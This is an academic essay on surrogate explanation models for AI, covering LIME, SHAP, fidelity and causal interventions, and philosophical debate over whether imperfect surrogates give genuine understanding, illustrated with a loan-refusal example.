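# Surrogate explanation models and causal judgement: when an imperfect explanation of an AI system is a genuine one

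## Surrogate explanations and the causal questions put to them

A surrogate explanation model, or surrogate, is a simple model that people fit to a complex one, called the target model or black box, so that they can reason about the complex one. Suppose a bank trains a neural network on its past loans to estimate an applicant's probability of default from salary, total debt, credit score and a few dozen other entries. The bank refuses everyone above some cutoff. A refused applicant wants to know why, but nobody at the bank can read the answer off the network, because training set its connection strengths and no engineer wrote its rules. As Fleisher notes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), programmers can know how every unit of such a network works and still not know why the whole network does what it does. So the bank fits a readable model, such as a short weighted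 sum or a small decision tree, to the network's behaviour and takes its reasons from that model.

If debt carries a large weight in the surrogate, the bank infers that debt strongly affects the network's decisions. But the surrogate computes something quite different from the network and sometimes disagrees with it, which is why critics charge that surrogates rationalise decisions instead of explaining them. How much the disagreement matters depends on what the applicant wants to know, which is mostly what would have changed the decision. A surrogate could be right about that while being wrong about much else.

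### How LIME builds a local surrogate

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Its explanations are local, meaning that each covers the target's behaviour around a single input. LIME only needs to feed the target inputs and read its outputs, so it requires no access to the target's internals.

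LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of an image, because the target may work on numbers that people can't interpret. It describes the input $x$ by a list $x'$ of ones and zeros, each recording whether one of these parts is present. It then makes variants by switching off a random number of parts, chosen at random. LIME converts each variant $z'$ back into a full input $z$ in the target's own format (for an image, with the missing patches greyed out), runs the target on it and records the output $f(z)$. In Fleisher's version of the loan case, the variants are copies of the refused application with a different credit score, debt total or salary.

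Variants close to the original count for more. LIME gives each one the weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. A variant at distance $\sigma$ gets about 37 per cent of full weight, and at twice that distance it gets under 2 per cent. LIME then looks for the surrogate that makes this sum as small as possible:

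$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad g \in G.$$

Here $f$ is the target, $G$ is the class of possible surrogates (linear models, in the standard version) and $g$ is a member of $G$. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$. It is the sum, over all variants, of the squared difference between $f(z)$ and $g(z')$ multiplied by the variant's weight. The term $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for up to $K$ non-zero weights and to infinity beyond that. An exact search under this rule is intractable, so they first pick $K$ features with Lasso, a regression method that pushes most weights to zero, and then fit the weights of those features by least squares.

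The refused applicant gets a handful of features, each with a signed weight. These weights can depend on the distance, the width $\sigma$, the number $K$ and the way of making variants, all of which the user of LIME has chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that the method can fail. If the target is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. Some behaviour also cannot be expressed in the chosen features. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a property of the whole image, which no list of present and absent patches can capture. LIME can report how well the surrogate fits the variants, which gives the user some warning.

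### Trees for the whole model, and SHAP

A global explanation covers the target's behaviour over its whole range of inputs. The simplest way to get one is to train a decision tree on the target's outputs. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes collecting a set of inputs (which need not be the original training data), running the target on them, and fitting the tree to the outputs. In the bank's case, the tree learns which applications the network would refuse, regardless of whether the applicants would have repaid. The tree might split first on debt and then, among applicants with low debt, on salary.

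A small tree will usually miss some of the target's behaviour. In one of their toy cases, a tree with seven leaves agreed with the target on 92 per cent of a grid of points. Within a single region, a tree of the same size can do at least as well, or a smaller tree can do equally well, and this is the basic argument for local surrogates. However, a local surrogate has less coverage, their word for the size of the region it gives information about.

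SHAP, introduced in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), produces a local explanation differently. It starts with the average prediction over all applicants, then reveals this applicant's features one at a time and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. The change can depend on which features are already known, so SHAP averages each feature's change over every possible order. This calculation comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint payoff among players. The resulting scores add up to the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average. Such scores are called feature attributions, and each is meant to measure how much one feature contributed to an output. Together they can also be treated as a model. Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP and LIME share a form, a baseline plus one term for each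 feature present, and they define any interpretable approximation of the original model as an "explanation model".

The scores also depend on which output the user wants explained. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) finds that the same credit model gets different scores depending on whether the output is a probability of default, its log-odds or the accept/reject decision. The scale can matter a lot. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses a case in which, given what is already known about an applicant, the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, while averaging the probabilities and converting back to log-odds gives about 1.05. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her is asking about the decision, and scores for the log-odds may not explain it.

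### Fidelity and the inputs behind it

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target's outputs on a stated set of inputs. It can be measured as the share of inputs on which the two agree for yes/no decisions, or as the average squared difference for numerical outputs. Because the surrogate is compared with the target rather than with the world, one that copies the target's mistakes scores better than one that corrects them.

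A fidelity figure means very little without a stated set of inputs. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network to separate two groups of points, chose one point to explain, and drew circles of four different sizes around it. Inside each circle they sampled 2,000 points and fitted a logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum classifier, to the network's answers. Agreement with the network improved as the circle shrank, then levelled off. But the weight on one of the two features was positive for the largest circle and negative for the smaller ones, so the same method gave opposite accounts of what that feature does for the same point. Each surrogate summarises its own region, and a user who does not know the region cannot tell which account she has been given.

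Some of the inputs may also be ones that nobody will ever submit. If a method changes features independently, it will eventually produce an applicant with a large mortgage and no income. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this as an "out-of-distribution" problem, because the method runs the model on inputs unlike anything in its data. High fidelity on such inputs matters little to a real applicant, though an engineer looking for faults might care about them.

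### Observing a feature and setting it

"What would have changed the answer?" is a causal question. On the philosopher James Woodward's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a "surgical" change to X that meets four conditions. First, it takes over X completely, so that X's usual causes no longer affect X. Second, it does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as happens when the act of handing over a pill makes patients feel better whatever the pill contains. Third, the intervention has no cause that affects Y by such a route. Fourth, it leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie on the path through X.

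A barometer illustrates why the conditions are needed. Low air pressure both lowers the reading and brings the storm. Someone who observes a low reading should therefore expect a storm, but pushing the dial down by hand doesn't change the chance of one. In symbols, $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading})$ differs from $P(\text{storm})$, while $P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low reading}))$ equals it, where *do* marks a value that someone has set.

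The same gap appears in the bank's files. If high salaries go with low debts, applicants with high salaries will have better predictions than average, partly because of their debts. But if we edit only the salary on one application and run the network again, any difference is due to the salary entry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate this with two features, each 0 or 1 with equal chance and always equal to each other, and a function that uses only the first: $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Observing that $x_2$ is 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, while setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves it at 1/2. For an input of two ones, SHAP therefore gives the unused feature half the credit if it fills in the unrevealed features by the observing rule, and none if it uses the setting rule. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the observing rule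 and used the setting rule as a convenient approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the setting rule is the correct one.

The difference matters in practice to a refused applicant. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a logistic regression to predict default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by both versions of the scores, then set up to ten features to their average values, one after another in ranked order. Predicted default fell far more when they followed the ranking from the setting version. This had to happen, because in a linear model the setting version of a feature's score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds change when that feature is set to its average. The experiment is therefore better read as an illustration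 than as a test, but it correctly illustrates that editing a feature the model never uses cannot reverse a refusal.

### Inputs, internal parts and the world

Even when we distinguish observing a value from setting it, a causal judgement about the loan model can be about any of three things. It can be about how the model's inputs affect its output, such as what happens to the prediction if the salary entry goes up. It can be about how the model's internal parts affect the output, such as what happens if an engineer switches off a group of units in the middle of the network. Or it can be about how things in the world affect one another, such as whether a higher salary makes a person more likely to repay.

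LIME, SHAP and surrogate trees provide direct evidence only about how inputs affect the output. Janzing and colleagues separate an applicant's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the algorithm, and claim only that the entered numbers cause the output. Such a result does not show anything about the system's internal parts. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) points out that a randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works.

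Confusing the model with the world can lead to the wrong choice of method. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes, and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40, plus noise. They then trained a sparse linear model on the data and ranked the genes by both versions of the scores. This time the observing version recovered more of the true genes. A sparse model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. A biologist looking for candidates for further testing wants to know about the dropped genes, whereas an applicant has no such interest in features that the bank's model ignores.

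However, her own question is partly about the world outside the network. If she pays off a credit card, her debt falls, and her credit score may rise some weeks later. The bank needs to know how paying off the card would change the entries on her form, and how those changes would affect the prediction. A surrogate of the network can help only with the second step, and it will have to account for changes to two entries at once.

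### One change at a time, and two together

That demand is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the target is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the input is $(1, 0)$, where $f = 0$. At this input, the slope of $f$ is $x_2 = 0$ along $x_1$ and $x_1 = 1$ along $x_2$, so the local linear surrogate is $g = x_2$.

For small changes to one feature, $g$ is right. If $x_2$ rises to 0.1, both functions give 0.1, and if $x_1$ rises to 1.1, both stay at 0. For this target, $g$ happens to be right for single changes of any size. If both features change, $g$ is off by $(x_1 - 1)x_2$. This error is a negligible 0.01 when each feature rises by 0.1, but it is 2 at $(3, 1)$, where $f = 3$ and $g = 1$. The error comes from the surrogate's zero weight on $x_1$, which is correct only while $x_2$ is 0. When $x_2$ is 1, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 3 adds 2 to the output of $f$.

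Woodward's framework allows for this kind of partial success. Hooke's law gives the force of a spring correctly until someone stretches the spring too far, and it still counts as causal information within that range. The surrogate has a range too, but its fidelity score may not show where the range ends. If inputs are drawn evenly from a square around $(1, 0)$ that extends a distance $r$ in each direction, the best linear fit is $g = x_2$ whatever the size of the square, and it captures a share $1/(1 + r^2/3)$ of the variation in $f$. That share is 99.7 per cent for $r = 0.1$ and 43 per cent for $r = 2$, which gives the smallest such square that contains $(3, 1)$.

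Suppose $x_1$ is the applicant's income as a multiple of what she earns today, $x_2$ is the share of the loan that a guarantor would cover, and $f$ is a score that must reach the bank's cutoff. She starts at $(1, 0)$, where the surrogate implies that she should find a guarantor and ignore her income. If the cutoff is 0.5, this is sound advice, because a guarantor for half the loan would get her approved. If the cutoff is 2, a doubled income and a guarantor for the full loan would get her approved, but she will conclude from the surrogate that nothing can help, because $x_2$ cannot exceed 1.

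## Whether a false model of a model can explain it

The same surrogate gave the loan applicant good advice under one cutoff and bad advice under another. Some critics would say she should have expected this, because a surrogate was never an explanation of the target model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" (quoted by the philosopher Páez in *Axe the X in XAI*), because if one matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. Boris Babic and colleagues argued in 2021 that surrogates for medical AI supply rationales that need not be the actual reasons for a prediction, or have any causal connection with it. In their view, a doctor who reads one gets only "ersatz understanding", the false impression of understanding the system better.

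Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection. He restates it in what he takes to be its strongest form:

- P1: The surrogate does not compute the same function as the target.
- P2: The surrogate has imperfect fidelity, so it sometimes gives a different output from the target.
- P3: If a surrogate computes a different function and has imperfect fidelity, it probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
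- Conclusion: Surrogates do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

"Significant" here means enough for the purposes people use surrogates for. The conclusion is that a surrogate gives some real understanding but too little to be useful, which is a milder claim than the charge of Babic and colleagues.

If "function" is meant in the mathematical sense, P1 adds nothing to P2, because two functions that give different outputs for even one input are different functions. Fleisher elsewhere speaks of a different algorithm, which is the better reading because two programs can give the same output for every input and still compute it by different steps.

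P2 is less secure than Fleisher allows. Rudin's argument works against a surrogate for the target's whole range of inputs, but a local surrogate could match the target perfectly around one application and still be no substitute for it anywhere else. Many neural networks are made up of exactly linear pieces, so a linear surrogate can have perfect fidelity in a small enough region. Still, most surrogates do make errors, and Fleisher accepts both premises and attacks P3 instead.

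### Fleisher's reply

To argue against it, he needs an account of understanding, which he takes mostly from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. On this account, a person understands why something happened if she grasps an explanation of it. The explanation is information about causal patterns, which are regularities, possibly with exceptions, in what would change if someone intervened. To grasp it, she has to accept it and be able to use and manipulate the information in it. The applicant would meet this condition if she accepted that her debt led to the refusal and could work out what a smaller debt would have done.

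Fleisher offers this only as a sufficient condition, so there may be other ways to gain understanding. He also stresses that understanding comes in degrees. A layperson who knows that heat and drought make wildfires more frequent understands something about them, though a climate scientist understands more.

His main example of a false model that gives understanding is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates a gas's pressure $P$, volume $V$, amount $n$ and temperature $T$ through a constant $R$. Physicists derive it by assuming that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. No such molecules exist. The van der Waals equation corrects for both assumptions:

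$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT,$$

where $a$ allows for the attraction between molecules and $b$ for their size. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the ideal law gives a pressure of 0.998 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 0.994. In a half-litre container they give 49.9 and 40.0 bar. A student who knows only the ideal law will expect the pressure to double whenever someone halves the volume. In the large container she is almost exactly right, as the corrected equation gives a rise of 99 per cent. In the small one it gives a rise of only 55 per cent.

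The ideal gas law misdescribes how a gas works, and its predictions are always slightly off, yet for thin gases it supports correct judgements about what would change the pressure. According to P3, that combination is improbable. But bad models are false too, so Fleisher has to distinguish idealizations from mistakes. Idealizations are deliberate falsehoods that help people understand something. He proposes three signs of an idealization and argues that LIME has all of them.

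The most obvious sign that a false model can explain its target is simplification. Anyone can do the arithmetic in $PV = nRT$, and anyone with pen, paper and enough time can compute a LIME surrogate, but nobody could do the same for a large network. Fleisher admits that simplification is weak evidence by itself, since it is easy to invent a model that is both simple and false. It counts only alongside ordinary evidence that the model works, such as successful predictions.

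An idealization can also show what makes no difference. When physicists set the attraction between molecules to zero, competent readers know the value is false and infer that attraction hardly affects the pressure of a thin gas. Fleisher thinks LIME does something similar when it greys out the unimportant parts of an image. In his example, LIME picked out the snow in the background of images that a classifier sorted into wolves and huskies, so the developers could see that the animal made little difference.

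This sign fits LIME less well than it fits the gas law. If LIME's user has capped the surrogate at five features, the sixth most important feature gets a weight of zero, however much it matters. An applicant who sees the five features on a chart will probably think the bank's model ignored the sixth, since she has no reason to regard its absence as an obvious falsehood.

The remaining sign is a focus on one causal pattern over others that are just as real. Biologists use a game-theory model to explain how vampire bats could have evolved to share blood with bats that failed to feed. In the model, the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect evolution, but biologists leave them out to highlight the long-term benefit of returning favours. According to Fleisher, LIME focuses on small changes and so ignores features that would matter only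 if they changed drastically. He thinks this suits applicants, who can more easily make a small change to their income than an enormous change to the loans they have already taken out.

A zero weight can flag that a feature makes no difference, or it can focus the explanation by leaving out a feature that does make a difference but that the modeller has set aside. These uses conflict because LIME's output looks the same in both cases. A user who takes a deliberate omission as a sign of irrelevance will make the same mistake as the applicant who ignored her income.

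### What physicists know about the gas law

Physicists can use the ideal gas law safely because they know what it leaves out and can calculate how much error the omission causes. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points to the virial equation, which adds a series of correction terms to the ideal law, each derived from a more detailed model of the molecules. In a thin gas the corrections become vanishingly small, so physicists have independent grounds for saying when they can ignore interactions between molecules.

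Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, argue that users of a surrogate can't form a clear idea of how it simplifies the network, or of when the things it leaves out might become important, because nobody knows how the network turns inputs into outputs. That lack of knowledge is why the bank fitted a surrogate in the first place. Knoks and Raleigh still agree with Fleisher that, in principle, a simplified model can give at least some genuine understanding of a network.

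This is a serious objection to the analogy, but it needs qualifying, because the bank can run its network on any application with almost no effort, even though it cannot read the network. If the surrogate leaves out income, someone at the bank can change the income entry and see what happens. The bank cannot check every possible application, since thirty yes-or-no entries already allow more than a billion, and the guarantor example shows that the problem may come from a combination of changes. The applicant usually cannot run the network at all. People can therefore partly remedy the ignorance that Knoks and Raleigh describe, but only if they have access to the target and some idea of which changes to try.

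Fleisher answers such worries by pointing out that scientists are often no better off. They know about subatomic particles and the climate only through models, which they judge by their predictions and other ordinary scientific standards. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty. But because scientists test their models, the analogy with science is no reason to trust a surrogate that nobody has tested.

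According to Knoks and Raleigh's summary, the philosopher Juan Durán holds that a surrogate needs more than good predictions to explain its target. The two must also have a formal connection, such as an isomorphism (a one-to-one match of structure) or a similarity. Without one, he argues, there is no basis for applying claims about the surrogate to the target, and he complains that nobody spells the connection out. Knoks and Raleigh agree, and add that isomorphisms and similarities are far too easy to find unless someone specifies which ones count.

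LIME makes one explicit link between the surrogate and its target by fitting the surrogate to the target's outputs. But Durán would not consider matching outputs enough. He compares surrogates to Ptolemy's astronomy, which could reproduce the apparent backward motion of the planets without explaining it.

The comparison is a good one, but it supports a different requirement from his. Ptolemy kept the Earth at rest and had Mars move on a small circle whose centre travelled around a larger one. An astronomer using this model could predict fairly well when Mars would appear to turn back. Mars actually appears to turn back because the Earth overtakes it, so the timing would change if the Earth moved faster. Ptolemy's model cannot represent that change, because its Earth does not move, so the astronomer would get the causal judgement wrong. To avoid this mistake, the bank needs a surrogate whose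 outputs match the network's under the changes that interest the applicant. The two models' inner workings do not have to match.

### Sullivan's test for idealizations

Sullivan also accepts that a model can contain falsehoods without being faulty, and she asks what makes some falsehoods acceptable. She contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, RIVM treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This assumption put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and RIVM later removed it. Both the gas law and the Dutch model contain deliberate falsehoods, but RIVM's distorted what people wanted to learn from the model.

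Her framework, SIDEs (Separating Idealization from Deceptive "Explanations"), has four steps. Researchers first state the explanation's purpose, since a surrogate that helps an engineer find faults may not help an applicant who wants to reverse a refusal. Second, they say what kind of idealization they are using and what justifies it. Third, they turn its ideals into a testable rule. Fourth, they check what users take away from the explanation, because lay readers may not realise they are looking at an idealization. An idealization fails if it falls short at any step or if the steps do not fit together.

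For the second step, Sullivan takes as a working hypothesis the philosopher Michael Strevens's minimalist view that a good idealization distorts only factors that make no difference to the outcome. She reads Fleisher as holding that LIME idealizes in this way, and objects that he never tests whether it does. She then considers three possible rules, where $b$ is the black box and $e$ is the surrogate.

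- Map: $b(x) = e(x)$ for every input $x$.
- Elimination: $b(X - Y) = b(X)$ for every set $Y$ of features that the surrogate marks as irrelevant, where $X$ is the full set of features. In other words, someone could take those features away and the black box would still reach the same decision.
- Prob: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold $t$.

LIME and SHAP fail Map. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method agreed with the black box only about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often scored lower. LIME and SHAP do better on the probabilistic version of Map, but she thinks even a probability of 0.8 may be too low to support a causal claim. She knows of no experiment that tests Elimination, so her evidence there is indirect. Slack and colleagues (2020) produced LIME and SHAP explanations that hid the most important feature,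 and other researchers found that small changes to an input could greatly alter its explanation. She concludes that idealization failure is common, though this is a qualitative judgement based on other people's results.

The verdict depends heavily on the rules. The ideal gas law would also fail Map, because no real gas obeys it exactly. Map is therefore a poor test of idealizations, since it rejects the standard example of a successful one. It also requires local surrogates to agree with the model on all inputs, although their makers meant them only for a small region.

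Elimination is more promising, because researchers can apply it to one decision at a time and because it concerns the features that the surrogate leaves out. But it is too weak for some purposes. In the guarantor example, the surrogate $g = x_2$ left out the applicant's income. Removing her income leaves the score at 0 and the refusal in place, so the surrogate passes, even though this omission misled her about the higher cutoff. Elimination tests whether the omitted features were needed for the refusal, but she wanted to know what would reverse it.

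This is why Sullivan's insistence on starting from the purpose is valuable. She applies it to counterfactual explanations, which give changes to an application that would have reversed the decision. Defenders of the method say its results cannot be false, because programs find these changes by running the target model itself. But there are usually many such changes, and the method has to select some of them. Suppose the applicant's sex made the biggest difference. An explanation meant to guide her actions will leave this out because she cannot act on it, and the omission may hide discrimination. Sullivan would allow the omission as long as the bank makes clear that it is giving advice, not explaining why it refused her. She complains that researchers often evaluate such advice by how well users understand the model's decisions instead of by whether they could follow the advice.

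A method that fails as a minimalist idealization may still succeed as another kind of idealization. Chemists use two theories of bonding with incompatible assumptions because each captures something the other misses. Sullivan suggests people could use LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations together in the same way. Combining them might also offer some protection against manipulation, since the attacks that Slack and colleagues designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although their attacks on SHAP did affect LIME. But somebody would have to work out how to combine explanations that conflict, and a lay user may find several explanations more confusing than one. Sullivan also warns researchers against inventing a new kind of idealization just to declare a method successful.

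### Páez on toy surrogates

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, denies that toy surrogates are minimalist idealizations. A toy surrogate is a global surrogate that a lay person can follow, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree. Scientists sometimes simplify a model only until they have enough computing power to put the details back. Toy surrogates don't fit that description, because with all the details back they would be the black box again. Páez thinks they don't fit the minimalist view either, because it requires a model to contain the true difference-makers, and many small trees that use different features may do equally well on the same target. Machine-learning researchers call this the Rashomon effect. Páez infers that no known ground truth can decide between such trees, and that their value must lie in what people can do with them.

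The inference is hasty. Suppose that debt and credit score are so closely correlated among the bank's applicants that a tree using only debt and a tree using only credit score agree on every past application. Fidelity on those applications cannot decide between the trees, but there is still a fact about which entries the network responds to, and changing the debt entry alone will reveal it. The passage from Letham and colleagues (2015) that Páez quotes in support of multiplicity concerns readable models trained directly on data. The point has more force there because there is no black box to test.

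Páez's positive view does not depend on this argument. In *Axe the X in XAI*, he holds that explanation in the scientific sense is factive, meaning that an explanation must be true. Surrogates are false, so he would stop calling them explanations and rename the field "understandable AI". He thinks people show understanding through successful use. He follows the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who hold that a person understands something when she can tell what would have happened if things had been different and how to bring about a change she wants. Researchers can therefore test whether someone understands.

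Páez requires that a toy surrogate approximate its target reasonably well and that user studies show people can interpret it. One of his examples is a small decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from an opaque model of diabetes risk. A patient can follow its branches to see how lower cholesterol and less smoking together would affect the model's classification of her.

Páez's disagreement with Fleisher is partly verbal. Both judge a surrogate by whether people can use it to reason about what would change the target's output, but they differ over whether to call the result an explanation. The substantive question is what has to be true. Páez drops the demand for truth almost entirely, partly because many what-if statements cannot be verified. This is often the case in science, where nobody can rerun the evolution of bats, for example. But a what-if statement about a loan model's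 inputs is about as easy to verify as any causal claim. We can therefore allow the surrogate to be false and still require the judgements people draw from it to be true.

Even a completely true account might not help the applicant. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), whom Páez is answering, propose to explain a network's output by listing the input and all the network's weights and connections, then deducing the output from the list. Páez objects that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings would have worked equally well. This objection is weak against a bank that has its own network on file. A better objection is that the applicant could have an accurate list of a million weights and still not know which entry on her form to change.

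Páez also argues that local explanations cannot provide understanding unless the user already has some grasp of the whole model. Without it, he says, she learns only piecemeal correlations from tinkering with one input. He adds that local methods are fragile, and that just repeating the sampling can change their results. But he concedes that decision trees are also very sensitive to small changes in their training data, and that changing one split near the top affects the whole tree. An applicant who wants to know whether a smaller debt would have got her approved also does not need to know how the network treats everyone else. A global tree with high average fidelity could even be wrong about people like her.

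### Recent defences

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) makes the more practical point that human experts often give reasons that do not match the process behind their judgements, and that we rely on them anyway. It also cites a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with heat maps showing which parts of the x-ray influenced the AI than with the black-box AI alone.

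Neither point shows that the explanations were right about the AI. A heat map might help a radiologist by drawing her eye to the right part of the x-ray, regardless of which part the network relied on. And if experts often misdescribe their own reasoning, that is a better reason to check what they tell us than to relax the standard for machines. Wang and Yin (2021), which Hatherley and colleagues also cite, bears more directly on understanding. It found that explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's outputs would change when its inputs changed. But Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. In some studies, explanations made users rely on the AI more uncritically or perform worse than they would have without one.

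Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies that the readable models Rudin prefers are themselves simplifications of the world, and that people accept them because they are close enough to it. Oh sees no reason to treat a simplification of a black box differently.

The parallel is reasonable for a scientist who uses the model to learn about the world, but not for the applicant. If the bank decides with a small tree, the tree gives the exact grounds for her refusal, however badly it predicts who will repay. If the bank uses a network and a surrogate, the explanation she receives is an approximation. Rudin could accept everything Oh argues about science and still want the bank to use the tree.

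Oh also proposes that people who use surrogates should state the limits within which their claims hold, as physicists already do with the gas law. Oh calls this bounded factivity, but admits that it does not yet have measurable criteria, and without them it cannot distinguish good surrogates from bad ones.

The analogy with science cannot supply those criteria either. The gas law leads people to correct causal judgements even though it misdescribes how gases work and gets the outputs slightly wrong. Perfect fidelity is therefore not necessary, and the rationalization objection fails as an objection in principle. But P3 is only the claim that an imperfect surrogate "probably" gives no significant understanding, and that could be true of most surrogates in use today even though nothing in principle requires it. Fleisher comes close to conceding this when he notes that LIME and SHAP often disagree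 about which features mattered most, that some methods are open to manipulation, and that successful uses may be rare now. Whether the bank's surrogate is one of them depends on which changes the applicant is considering and whether the network would respond to them as the surrogate implies.

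## What the criterion demands

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the bank, and its model refuses exactly the 100 who have defaulted on an earlier loan. Of those 100, 98 live in district N, along with 10 applicants who have never defaulted. Two analysts who don't know how the model works each fit a surrogate to its decisions. Surrogate A is the rule "refuse if the applicant lives in N". It differs from the model on the 10 people in N without a default and the 2 defaulters outside N, so its fidelity is 98.8 per cent. Surrogate B is the rule "refuse if the applicant has a past default or a low income". It differs from the model on 70 people with low incomes and no default, so its fidelity is 93 per cent.

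A has higher fidelity than B. But clearing the default from a refused applicant's record, with nothing else on her form changed, would reverse the refusal for all 100 refused applicants. A ignores defaults, so it implies that this would reverse none of the refusals. B gives the right answer for 93 applicants, but it implies that the bank would still refuse the other 7 because they have low incomes. An auditor who relied on A would also wrongly conclude that the bank refuses people because of where they live.

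The rule "refuse if the applicant has a past default" would match the model exactly, so anyone using it could correctly answer every question about the model's decisions. No rule that short is likely to be exact for a real network, so analysts usually have to choose among flawed ones.

On the causal-judgement criterion, a surrogate is a genuine explanation if it enables the causal judgements needed for its purpose, even if its fidelity is imperfect. Applying the criterion therefore requires first specifying who is judging, which interventions they have in mind, what the judgements are for and how much error is tolerable.

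### Explanations as generalizations

The causal part of the criterion comes from Woodward, who extended his account of causation to explanation in 2003. On this account, to explain why a variable Y has the value y, we need to know that another variable X has the value x, and we need a generalization that links changes in X to changes in Y. The generalization must be at least approximately true, and it must give y when someone sets X to x. Setting X to at least one other value must also change Y, and the generalization must correctly give the new value.

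B meets these conditions for 93 of the refusals. A also meets them, as long as 98.8 per cent fidelity counts as approximately true, because Woodward allows X to stand for several variables at once. If an applicant clears her default and also moves out of N, the model will approve her, as A implies. A passes even though it attributes the approval entirely to the move, and changing the district alone never changes the model's decision.

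Woodward intended these only as minimum conditions. He and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock hold that an explanation is deeper if it answers more questions about what would have happened had things been different. This is why a rule usually explains more than a single counterfactual. "With an income of £31,000 you would have got the loan" covers one case. The applicant will probably infer that any higher income would also have worked, which may be false for a neural network. The choice of variable matters as well. In one of Woodward's examples, a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. Saying that it pecked because the card was red, rather than because it was scarlet, also tells us that it would have pecked at a crimson one.

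However, we can't measure depth just by counting correct answers. A correctly implies that changing an applicant's age, job title or phone number would not change the decision, and the list of such answers is endless. Some questions have to count for more than others, and we need a purpose to decide which.

### Which system, and which changes

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts questions about AI by whether they concern the world that produced the data, the model, or a single decision. His example of a question about a single decision is "How can I change my loan rejection?"

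Karimi also argues that disputes in explainable AI persist because researchers neglect an existing ground truth, the causal model that governs the system. He claims to prove that the true causal model is sufficient and necessary for explanation. Its sufficiency is unsurprising, because he defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what that model implies. Its necessity does not carry over to the bank's case, because B is not the true causal model of anything, yet 93 of its 100 answers about clearing defaults are correct. A complete set of answers may require the true model, but a refused applicant usually needs only a few.

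How many counterfactual explanations she needs depends on what she is trying to do. She needs only one to reverse the refusal, as long as she can make the change it describes, but to contest the refusal she needs to know every entry that mattered, including any that mattered only in combination with others. Counterfactual explanations may not tell her this, because the programs that find them usually report only the smallest changes that would have worked. Which changes count as small depends on a measure that somebody has to choose, and if the bank's measure treats a change of ethnicity as very large, the program may never report that change.

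### Who is judging, and what for

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define explainability relative to an audience and a purpose. They treat explaining as a social activity in which an explainer gives an audience information so that the audience will understand. Like Fleisher and Páez, they hold that someone who understands must be able to use the information, which for Nyrup and Robinson means drawing the relevant inferences.

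Nyrup and Robinson define explainability relative to an explainer, an audience and a conversation. A system is explainable to the extent that the explainer can supply information that lets the audience draw the inferences about the system needed for the purposes salient in that conversation. The question "Is this model explainable?" therefore cannot be answered without specifying the audience and the purpose. They then ask which inferences the audience needs to draw, what information would allow it to draw them, and who is supposed to provide that information.

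Their main case is a model that researchers built to predict whether patients at a military hospital in Beijing would recover consciousness within a year of a brain injury. It used brain scans and a few clinical details, and was 88 per cent accurate on patients from outside its training data. The researchers claimed it was also interpretable enough to reassure physicians and scientists about the significance of different predictors. But physicians and scientists may need different things. A scientist studying recovery might want to know which brain regions the model relies on. A doctor advising a family about life support might want to know whether a slightly different scan would have reversed the prediction for this patient. She may not be able to learn that from a chart of the most important predictors.

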